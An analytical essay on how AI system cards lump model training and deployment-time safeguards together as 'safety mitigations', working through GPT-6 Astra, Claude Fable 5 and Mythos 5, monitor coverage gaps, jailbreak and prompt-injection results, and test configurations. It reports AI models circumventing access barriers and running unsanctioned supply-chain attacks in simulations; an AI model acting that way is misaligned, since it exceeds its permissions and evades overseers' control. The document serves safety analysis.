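# Model training and deployment-time safeguards under the single heading "safety mitigations"

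## What system cards count as a safety mitigation

An AI developer publishes a system card with a new model. The card describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what the developer has done to limit harm, often under a heading such as "safeguards" or "mitigations". A safety mitigation is any measure that the developer lists as reducing harm from the model, whether it is applied in training or at deployment.

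Where a safety mitigation acts determines whether it comes with a copy of the model. A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model means calculating with them, which anyone with the file and enough hardware can do. Model-level safeguards change the weights, so they are part of every copy of the file. Deployment-time safeguards act around the model while the developer or another host runs it, so someone who has only the weights doesn't get them.

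### How a safeguard gets into the weights

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) gives a fairly full account of the process. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of internet text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights with smaller, selected datasets so that the model behaves as a useful assistant. For GPT-4, human trainers wrote examples of good answers and ranked competing answers. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and used its scores to make GPT-4 more likely to give the kinds of answers people preferred.

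Refusal training teaches a model during post-training to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. OpenAI instructed its contractors to reward refusals for certain classes of prompt. It also used GPT-4 itself to grade responses, with a written rubric for sorting them into types such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model in training for refusing prompts known to be harmful. It also rewarded the model for answering a set of known-safe prompts, because an early version of GPT-4 had tended to refuse innocent questions too. The grader and rubric are used only during training, which changes the model's weights.

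Filtering the training data is also a model-level safeguard. Before pre-training GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to find and remove documents that probably contained inappropriate erotic text. A classifier used this way affects the model's weights but has no role after training. The same kind of classifier is a deployment-time safeguard when it runs between a user and a live model, so the name of a technique doesn't reliably indicate which kind of safeguard it is.

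### One request, from user to answer

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) opens with a user asking ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of the systems that would handle this question if it went to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

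The user's account comes first. Most people have general access. Trusted access programmes give vetted users a more permissive configuration. A configuration is the exact combination of weights, prompt and active safeguards behind a given test result or answer. OpenAI runs two trusted access programmes for Astra, one for security professionals and one for life-science organisations. The fireworks enthusiast presumably belongs to neither.

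Before the question reaches the model, the operator, meaning the company whose product the user is typing into, may have placed a system prompt ahead of it, which is a set of instructions the model has been trained to follow. System prompts can improve safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by rewriting the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product, and postponed fixing it through training until future releases. The new prompt helped claude.ai users immediately, but the weakness remained in the model's weights.

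System cards also count classifiers, which are separate systems that score inputs, outputs or the model's internal activations, and can block or reroute a response. The simplest arrangement has one check before the model and one after it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) explains that the company blocks some prompts before its video generator makes anything, and scans the finished video in case a bad prompt got through. Astra's arrangement is more elaborate. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, works out where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A question about fireworks may never reach the safety reasoner, in which case preventing a harmful answer depends almost entirely on the model's own training.

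That training takes effect when the model writes its reply. The older approach taught the model, roughly, either to comply or to refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completion, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. The reply might explain how to run a display safely but leave out the figure. Both methods count as refusal training as defined above.

In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations, the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to each word. If their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system stops sending words to the user while another check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. This is a deployment-time safeguard rather than a model-level one, although OpenAI has to train a new set of classifiers for each model. The classifiers only read the activations, so a copy of the weights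 would run without them.

A monitor reviews conversations or agent actions, during or after the event, and can escalate, pause or block. Astra has one that checks the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) and actions for signs that the model is doing something the user did not ask for. It covers Astra when the model is using tools, so it would matter more if the user had sent an agent to order the fireworks. It runs alongside the agent's work, and OpenAI warns that harm can happen before it intervenes. The term "monitor" is used loosely, since OpenAI calls the two-step blocking system described earlier a "misuse monitor" even though it does a classifier's job.

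The last mitigation is account enforcement, which means restricting, reviewing or banning users based on their activity. A single question about fireworks should not trigger it. OpenAI sets risk thresholds for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and an account that reaches one may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban.

### Two lists from 2026

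In the Astra card, OpenAI introduces its safeguards as layers spread across "model refusals, system level monitors, as well as offline detection". Of these three, only the refusals are in the model's weights. Offline detection takes place outside the live conversation. The same "Safeguards" section also covers trusted access, account enforcement and security controls, among other measures.

It makes sense to present model training and deployment-time safeguards together. Someone attacking the hosted service has to get past all of them, so the host cares about their combined protection. OpenAI wants the layers to fail independently, and for biology it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers and offline measures for that reason. It also tells readers that refusal is only one layer. But a description of the combined safeguards misleads readers who apply it to a setting where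 most of them are missing.

Anthropic's list concerns what it calls CB-1: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having that ability and names the protections it applies in response:

- classifier guards that work in real time
- access controls over who gets an exemption from those guards
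- a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses
- threat intelligence
- rapid response to jailbreaks, the prompts that people devise to get around safeguards
- security controls against theft of the weights

Security controls, such as encryption and access limits, protect the model's weights and do not govern its behaviour. They are neither model-level nor deployment-time safeguards in the sense used above, so it is odd to group them with classifiers.

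This list omits refusal training, though Anthropic plainly does it. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic refers to outside evaluators testing versions of its models with and without "harmlessness training". It also ran many of its own weapons tests on a helpful-only model, a version trained to assist without harmlessness training, which developers use to measure underlying capability. The list comes with no explanation for the omission. Perhaps Anthropic named only what it adds once a model crosses the threshold, since harmlessness training is part of its ordinary practice, or perhaps it puts little trust in refusals against a determined attacker. It seems clear that a reader cannot infer from such a list how the weights will behave by themselves.

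The same card gives a very clear example of deployment-time safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is the public product, with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train rival models on its outputs, and work on frontier AI development. When one of these classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic's main API blocks the request by default. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 is far ahead on tests such as exploit development. That gap comes from the classifiers and the fallback. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the same arrangement for the successor models.

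### The Frontier Model Forum's five categories

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, sorts "frontier mitigations" into five categories. This classification is more useful for this purpose than either card's list. Mitigations in the first two categories work by changing the model's weights.

| Category | What it tries to do | Examples | Alters the weights? |
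|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keep dangerous knowledge or skill out of the model | Filtering training data, unlearning, distillation into a narrower model | Yes |
| Behavioural alignment | Shape how the model responds and what it does on its own | Training on refusal examples, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Yes |
| Detection and intervention | Spot worrying use and respond to it | Classifiers, probes on activations, human review | No |
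| Access control | Decide who may use the model, and what the model may touch | Identity checks, access tiers, staged release, sandboxing | No |
| Supporting ecosystem | Help others defend themselves | Sharing threat information, funding defensive research, early warning | No |

Of the first two categories, capability limitation aims to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, while behavioural alignment leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to use it for harm. The Forum is cautious about both, and notes that someone can get around capability limits by supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training.

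The "No" for access control needs a small qualification. The Forum mentions that a developer might give safety researchers a version of the model with less refusal training. People in different access tiers would then be using different weights, even though the identity check itself does not change any weights.

Anthropic's CB-1 list does not fit the scheme neatly. The Forum excludes organisational security from its scope, so protection against weight theft has no obvious place in the table. The Forum also treats bug bounties as a way to test mitigations, while Anthropic counts its bounty as a protection. Even companies that work together on the concept of safety mitigations have not settled its boundaries.

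### A habit that goes back to GPT-4

The GPT-4 system card already used "mitigations" for both changes to the model and safeguards outside it. OpenAI compared an early version of the model, with "minimal safety mitigations", with the launch version, and credited the launch version's safer behaviour to the mitigations it had applied. The two versions differed in their fine-tuning, so in that passage the phrase mostly means changes to the weights. A footnote on the same page refers to "non-model mitigations such as use policies, access controls, and monitoring for abuse".

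OpenAI separated model training from deployment-time safeguards in the body of the document, with sections called "Model Mitigations" and "System Safety". It said it wanted both because a trained refusal affects every use of the model, while what counts as harmful depends on the setting. A threat to kill is unacceptable from a children's chatbot but may be fine in a short story. Safety training leaves less for monitoring and classifiers to catch, but it cannot make all of those distinctions.

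Later documents differ on whether to separate training safeguards from deployment safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, separates model-level mitigations, such as safety training against harmful tasks, from product-level ones, such as sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment). A year later, the summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring together. The phrase "safety mitigations" also appears in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

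Results, like lists of mitigations, can combine the effects of model training and deployment-time safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports on attacks that try to extract a model's hidden reasoning. On average, the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its launch safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. This is a large improvement for the hosted product, but both the model and its safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the figures alone cannot show how much of it came from changes to the weights.

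A reader of a system card therefore needs to know which of the listed measures would still work if someone else ran the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. If a user asks a downloaded copy the fireworks question, there is no account to review and no classifier unless the new host installs one, and the new host writes the system prompt. The model keeps its trained behaviour, at least until the new host trains it again.

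## Sorting the listed measures by where they act

A published card rarely marks which of its safeguards are in the weights. A reader can usually work it out by asking three questions about each measure:

1. Does it act when the weights run on another machine with an empty prompt?
2. Who can switch it off?
3. Which products and interfaces does it cover?

A safeguard is model-level if it still limits harm in the model's answer when someone copies only the weights file to their own computer, loads it into ordinary software for running models, and types a request with no system prompt. This setup removes everything the developer adds as host. The system prompt has to be left out because a good one can make a model much more careful than its training alone would.

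Safeguards that look alike on a list can differ in who can switch them off. Nobody can simply switch off trained refusals, although someone who holds the weights can weaken them with more training. The developer normally controls whether a classifier is on and may set it differently for some customers, as Anthropic does for the vetted partners who use Mythos 5. The operator controls the system prompt. A safeguard that an attacker can switch off offers little protection against that attacker, but it may still prevent many accidents.

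A deployment-time safeguard works only where someone has connected it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, describes checking uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material on the products the company runs itself. The same safeguard can also behave differently from one product to the next. Fable 5's fallback to an older model is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but developers must opt in when they use its main API, the interface through which their software sends requests to the model. Trained refusals vary less because every product that runs the same weights starts from the same training.

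### The safeguards listed for GPT-6 Astra

The table applies the questions to Section 10.2 of the Astra card, where OpenAI describes how it guards against people misusing the model for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and against the model taking harmful cyber actions that nobody asked for. The section also covers threat modelling and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. The table leaves these out because they help OpenAI choose and check its safeguards but do not themselves stop a harmful answer.

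| Safeguard | Acts on a bare copy with an empty prompt? | Who can switch it off? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes | Nobody, though anyone holding the weights can try to train it away | Every product that runs these weights |
| Stricter refusal boundary | The trained behaviour is there, but probably inactive | OpenAI, which enables it selectively | Accounts assessed as higher risk and other high-risk settings |
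| Activation classifiers | No | OpenAI | Higher-risk uses, plus part of the topic check on all conversations |
| Two-tier misuse monitor | No | OpenAI, which relaxes some limits for vetted users | All conversations, but only for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| Misalignment monitoring | No | OpenAI; some users can resume a paused task, but monitoring continues | ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, but not the Chat Completions API |
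| Account enforcement | No | OpenAI | Accounts that reach a risk threshold, with practice varying by product |
| Trusted access | No | OpenAI, which decides who qualifies | Vetted life-science organisations; vetted organisations and individuals in cybersecurity |
| Security controls | No, since they protect the file and do not govern the model's behaviour | OpenAI | Weights, customer data and infrastructure |

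OpenAI does not publish a list of who can turn each safeguard on or off. Where the table names only OpenAI, that is an inference from the fact that the company runs the safeguard on its own systems.

Only safety training gets an unqualified yes, but that one row covers a lot of work, so counting rows is a poor guide to how much protection the weights provide. OpenAI trained Astra against jailbreaks as well as ordinary harmful requests. For cybersecurity, it also built simulated agent tasks, some based on real traffic, to teach the model to act safely as well as answer safely. OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the "primary lever" for addressing misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

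OpenAI uses the misuse monitor to block some dual-use help (help with both legitimate and harmful uses) that Astra's trained refusals would let through, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or running vulnerability research at scale. A copy of the model without the monitor would therefore answer some questions that the hosted product blocks, even if nobody had tampered with its training. Trusted access relaxes these extra restrictions for vetted users, who remain under monitoring and still cannot get the highest-risk kinds of help.

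The monitor's reach is also narrower than "all conversations" suggests. Like the fireworks question, a request for help with ordinary fraud should pass the first tier without reaching the second.

Misalignment monitoring has the most complicated coverage. OpenAI runs it in ChatGPT, in Codex (its coding agent) and in the Responses API, an interface for outside developers. It does not apply the monitoring to Astra in the Chat Completions API, another developer interface, because that interface does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. Responses API requests that use neither a persistent chain of thought nor WebSockets (connections that stay open) are only partly covered. The monitor checks these requests and can alert the customer, but they carry no identifier linking them to earlier requests, so the system cannot reconstruct the agent's whole course of action or pause it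 automatically.

A customer therefore cannot turn the monitor off but can choose an interface without it. OpenAI's explanation makes the gap look fairly modest, since an agent that cannot reason while it uses tools is presumably less able to carry out a long, unauthorised plan. The explanation does not obviously rule out tool use without reasoning, though. The card's overview refers to monitoring on "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment, so someone who read only the overview would miss the exception.

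The interface also determines what happens after an alarm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the model's release, people using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a paused action before continuing, while a task running through the API stops.

Account enforcement depends partly on what information customers choose to send. Many people use a model through another company's app, and their requests may all arrive under that company's account. OpenAI lets these companies attach a safety identifier to their traffic so it can act against one end user without cutting off the rest. If a company omits the identifier, OpenAI presumably has little information about who sent a request beyond the company's account.

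The table leaves out safety context and Auto-review, which OpenAI describes elsewhere in the card. Safety context brings together warning signs from across a user's conversations. In Auto-review, a second model checks certain commands before Codex can run them outside its sandbox. Neither would come with a copy of Astra's weights. The table also does not apply to every GPT-6 model. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the same card in late September, but gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models.

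### A trained boundary with an outside switch

Astra's stricter refusal boundary is hard to sort because it depends on both the model's weights and OpenAI's account systems. OpenAI trained Astra on a standard set of limits for cybersecurity and a more conservative set. The model helps with much dual-use work under the standard limits but refuses most of it under the conservative ones, which OpenAI applies to accounts it assesses as higher risk. OpenAI also trained a similar adjustable boundary for biology, which it can enable in high-risk scenarios.

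A bare copy would have both sets of limits but no account history to choose between them. OpenAI does not explain what signal turns on the stricter limits. If the signal comes from outside the model, as seems likely, a copy with an empty prompt would behave roughly as Astra's training makes it behave for an ordinary user. Someone who knew how might be able to activate the stricter limits, but a person with bad intentions would have no reason to. A prediction of how the weights would behave for such a person should therefore exclude the stricter limits, even though training produced them.

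The arrangement makes more sense on the hosted service, where OpenAI can restrict a suspicious user without making the model less useful to everyone else. The model itself refuses, so OpenAI needs to have noticed the user but doesn't need a classifier to catch that particular exchange. Someone with a new account and a clean record would presumably start with the standard limits. OpenAI also gives its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users, so flagging a user changes both how the model behaves and what information the monitors receive.

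Astra's protections for teenagers work in much the same way. OpenAI built age-specific limits into post-training, including limits on romantic roleplay and content about eating disorders. The model applies them when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. A bare copy would keep the training but have no account information for predicting a user's age. It would also lack OpenAI's product-level protections, such as parental controls and reminders to take a break from ChatGPT.

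### Classifiers fitted to a particular model

Activation classifiers are separate from the model's weights, although they read values from inside the model and OpenAI fits them to each model individually.

Anthropic's defences against cyber misuse illustrate the distinction. A probe, which is a classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all of Fable 5's traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the outputs of both determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan then set up a bug bounty with two contests. In one, invited testers attacked Fable 5 in private. In the other, the public attacked the older Claude Opus 4.8, which had similar defences.

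Anthropic could use the same language-model classifier in both contests, but it had to train another probe for Opus 4.8, using the same data, because the activations came from a different model. The probe therefore depends closely on one set of weights, though it is separate from them. A host that retrained the main model might well have to retrain the probe too, or at least check that it still worked.

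A reader also cannot tell from the label "activation classifier" which conversations the classifiers cover or can interrupt, because Astra uses them in two places. In higher-risk uses, they can interrupt an answer while it is streaming to the user. Others help with the quick topic check that OpenAI runs on every conversation, alongside an updated version of an older classifier.

### Instructions that the model was trained to obey

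A system prompt is easier to classify as a deployment-time safeguard, because the operator supplies the text and a copy of the model's weights alone doesn't include it. But its effect depends on the weights, and on how well training has taught the model to follow instructions.

OpenAI's confirmation policy combines training with deployment-time instructions. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with actions that have serious consequences, and gives the deployed agent written instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI tested several models with and without those instructions in simulated workplaces, using ambiguous requests and complicated permissions to make mistakes more likely.

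GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, produced unintended outcomes such as data leaks or unauthorised payments in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. The policy's instructions made a large difference to Sol, but most of Astra's improvement over Sol was present without them. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these rates are weak evidence of how often either model goes wrong in normal use. But they give readers a reason to ask for the rates with and without a prompt when a developer credits it with making an agent safer.

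Developers can also change the prompt to fix problems after training, as with the claude.ai prompt on self-harm. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI's red-teamers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. The company updated the confirmation policy, and the changes dealt with the problems in the scenarios it tested, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

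If a classifier flags that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt during the conversation to steer the response. A copied model run by someone else would still be good at following instructions, but it would have neither the classifier nor the added text. The new host might use that ability by writing a prompt with the opposite aim.

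### Anthropic's hidden safeguards of June 2026

For two days in June 2026, Anthropic had safeguards that further blurred the line between training and deployment-time measures. They applied to people using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI models, for instance by building pre-training pipelines or designing specialised chips. Anthropic has since removed the original description from its card, but the software developer Simon Willison had copied it to his blog. According to the passage he quoted (Willison, 2026), the safeguards would be invisible to the user. Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, and no other model would take over.

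Anthropic named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the instructions the model receives. Steering vectors add a chosen pattern to the model's activations as it runs, to push its behaviour in a particular direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often as a separate add-on, and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

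Prompt changes and steering leave the weights file unchanged, so they are deployment-time safeguards. Fine-tuning can be either a model-level or a deployment-time safeguard. It creates or changes weights, but a host can load a small add-on for some requests and leave it out for others. In its revised card, Anthropic describes the original safeguards as "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities. If Anthropic used such an add-on, someone who copied only the main weights would not get it, so the safeguards would have been outside the model even where they involved training.

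They could still markedly affect how the model worked. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in the model. It found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

Users objected to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what someone asks or openly refuse. One practical argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible block shows people which requests to reword. Anthropic argued more generally for enforcement, saying that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models and that a technical restriction would also affect the people most willing to ignore those terms. Neither argument addresses the problem of honest users getting worse answers without knowing why.

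On 11 June, Anthropic said in a statement to *WIRED* that Willison (2026) reposted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. It replaced them with a classifier that triggers the same visible fallback or block as Fable 5's other classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

The answer to the bare-copy question is "no" for both the original measure and its replacement, but outsiders can check the replacement much more easily. Someone who tested Fable 5 on chip design during those two days could not have known whether a poor answer reflected the model's ability or a hidden intervention. With the replacement, users are told when another model has answered.

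The episode is also a reason to put a date on any inventory. The revised card still has 9 June on its cover, and the change appears in a changelog dated 11 June, so two people could cite the same card and describe different safeguards.

### Words that lead to sorting errors

The word "trained" probably causes the most confusion. OpenAI describes the second tier of its misuse monitor as a "specially trained safety reasoner". This is a separate model that checks Astra's responses, and training it did not change Astra's weights. Anthropic's wording can be even more confusing because its classifiers are themselves Claude models, prompted or fine-tuned to detect violations. "A fine-tuned Claude model" may therefore mean the classifier, while the Claude model that the user is talking to has had no such training.

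Descriptions of classifier training can look very much like descriptions of refusal training. To build Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added examples that imitated jailbreaks and then kept adding attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, where it saw the greatest potential for widespread abuse. This work improved the classifiers but did not make Fable 5 itself more likely to refuse. Readers can distinguish the two kinds of training by checking which system the developer trained.

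Headings can also mislead about where a measure acts. The Astra card's "Realtime Model Safeguards" section covers misalignment monitoring and the misuse monitor, both of which are outside the model. OpenAI describes the model-level work under a separate heading about safety training. Under "Claude's training", Anthropic's 2025 post mentions adjusting the system prompts of deployed models in the same sentence as updating the reward models used in training, although only the reward-model work leads to a change in Claude's weights.

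"Refusal" also needs checking, because developers use it both for blocks and for replies in which the model itself declines. When a classifier blocks a Fable 5 request on the main API, Anthropic returns a "reason for the refusal". Anthropic also reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding tasks, hit a "safety refusal" and fell back to Opus 4.8. That fallback is part of the classifier system, so the figure doesn't measure how often the underlying model would have declined.

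Outside testers can also combine the effects of model training and deployment-time safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested Astra in a safeguarded configuration and counted both complete blocks and replies that avoided giving a substantive answer. This is a reasonable way to test the hosted service, since either result denies the user help, but it does not give a refusal rate for the weights alone.

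## Finding which configuration each result describes

The same model can produce very different results in different configurations. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show a security flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks in its standard configuration and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the more permissive access that OpenAI gives vetted security defenders. The 2.4% is therefore a poor measure of Astra's skill, though it is a better guide than the 92% to what an ordinary customer can get.

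### Five configurations and the question each one answers

Most safety results describe one of five configurations. Each row of the table adds a layer of protection to the row above it.

| Configuration | What it adds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Nothing | What could the model do if it tried to help with everything? |
| Trained model alone | Refusal training and other safety training | How do the weights behave with no host around them? |
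| Trained model with system prompt | The operator's instructions | How does the model behave inside a particular product when nothing blocks it? |
| Model with real-time classifiers | Automatic blocking | How much harmful help can someone get from a conversation with the hosted service? |
| Full service with account enforcement | Reviews, restrictions and bans | How much can a persistent user get before the host stops them? |

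The top two rows matter most to someone asking about a copy of the weights, because the other three include things that only a host supplies. A helpful-only result estimates what a person could get from the copy after removing its refusals. A result for the trained model alone estimates what the copy would do before anyone tampered with it. Some developers also test a worst case by fine-tuning a model towards harm, mainly when they plan to release its weights.

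The full service is the hardest configuration to test, though developers often rely on it in their arguments. On biological weapons, for example, OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to slow the attacker down. This is a claim about the full service, but the part of the card on account enforcement describes the process without giving any rates, such as how many harmful requests a user typically makes before a ban.

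The outside jailbreak tests covered nearly the full service. Four private red-teaming companies attacked Astra through a special interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. Ordinary attackers don't get that feedback, so in this respect the test was harder on the safeguards than normal use would be. The companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The test presumably left out account enforcement, since banning the testers would have interrupted their work.

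Some results fit none of the rows. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on a prepared set of conversations, which measures how well the monitor spots harmful content, not how often Astra produces it. How much a model may reason before it answers is also part of the configuration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well Astra solved competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could, half of the time, solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This estimate is useful to people studying whether monitors can follow a model's reasoning, but OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a mode without reasoning.

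### Where developers put the label

OpenAI states the configuration for many of Astra's results, usually in a sentence before the table or chart, so people who copy only the table leave out that information.

OpenAI ran its production benchmarks, which it built from difficult real conversations, "without system-level safeguards" to check the model's underlying behaviour. It also left the production safeguards out of the jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks that sought high-risk biological help and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. These figures describe the trained models alone, so they don't show that 94% of such attacks worked against the hosted version of Sol, which also had classifiers. The comparison also somewhat favours Astra because OpenAI generated the attacks to break earlier models, although half came from an attacking model that had not contributed to Astra's training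 data.

Tests of whether a model respects restrictions have a similar label. In one, the model meets a barrier during office work, such as a message denying it access to a file. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI notes that its controls outside the model would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts. The 19% is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who runs the weights without such controls, if their tasks resemble those in the test. It probably overstates how often a ChatGPT or Codex user would see Astra get around a restriction.

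OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard developer prompt that discourages deceptive behaviour in all of its own products. A product that an outside company builds on Astra with its own prompt may therefore be closer to the tested configuration than ChatGPT is.

OpenAI included the product's system prompt when it simulated Astra's work in Codex. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. A monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor was used only to measure behaviour and could not stop it, so the result describes a trained model with a system prompt and no monitoring safeguard.

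Other labels are harder to interpret. OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour towards teenagers with "U18 protections in place". Those protections are partly in the weights and partly in the product, and the label doesn't show whether the product-level part affected the scores. Either way, a reader can't attribute the difference between the teenage scores and the production benchmarks to age.

Gray Swan tested what OpenAI calls Astra's "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, so "safeguards-enabled" might refer to safety training or to separate systems running alongside the model. It is also unclear whether Sol had equivalent safeguards.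 Astra seems to have improved a lot over Sol, but these figures can't show how much of the improvement is in the weights.

Developers can also get the configuration wrong. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

Summaries tend to omit the labels. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, calls Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks, based on offline tests and red-teaming. The jailbreak tests described above covered the model alone, while much of the red-teaming covered the model together with its safeguards. The page's final point combines safer answers to difficult requests, measured without system-level safeguards, with more consistent treatment of teenagers, measured with protections on. These claims may all be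 true, but a reader has to check the full card to learn which configuration each one describes.

Anthropic has a neater method for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights. It labels each result with the name that suits the context of the test. A score for Mythos 5 describes the model with the relevant classifiers lifted, and a score for Fable 5 describes the public product. People who quote a score are much more likely to keep this label, because it is the name of the model. The label still omits details such as the system prompt, and it could confuse readers who assume that two names mean two models.

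### Outside tests of the model and the product

An outside organisation may test several configurations for the same card. SecureBio had access to a pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version for biology and two configurations with safeguards. For SecureBio's capability tests, OpenAI turned off the production classifiers so that the testers could see as much of the model's ability as possible.

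Each result therefore has to be matched to the configuration that produced it. Astra's score of 57.8% on a virology test came from the pre-release model. The helpful-only version reached 83% of published performance on a task in which an agent must rebuild biological AI models from research papers. SecureBio's refusal rates came from a safeguarded configuration. Because these configurations differ, combining the three results under "SecureBio tested Astra" would describe a system that nobody had tested.

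The best-known test of Astra by the UK institute, AISI, also left out part of the product. AISI reported the test on 28 September 2026 in a post called *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. AISI gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment and watched whether it attacked targets outside its assignment.

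According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed attack. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. The cyber classifiers were off, and AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The 29.2% is therefore evidence of what the model may do when those safeguards are missing or fail, not an estimate of how often customers would encounter the behaviour. Astra may also have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation, which AISI considered the test's main limitation.

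In the Astra card, OpenAI describes what appears to be the same evaluation but gives different figures. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The difference between 12% and 29.2% may come from different runs or a different definition of a completed attack, but neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains it. OpenAI doesn't mention in that passage that the classifiers were off, so readers who relied on the card alone might think Astra had got past them.

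In a report on an incident during its testing in July 2026, AISI explained that it disables developers' filters to bring out a model's underlying capabilities, and that its test conditions were "not reflective of how frontier models are made available to the general public". OpenAI likewise said that incidents in outside tests of its models had involved "reduced-safeguard configurations".

Reports of a later test make its configuration less clear. In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled safeguards among the test's limitations. "Safeguards" is vaguer than "cyber classifiers" and leaves open whether the models still had their ordinary refusal training. The network also had no human defenders,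 and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

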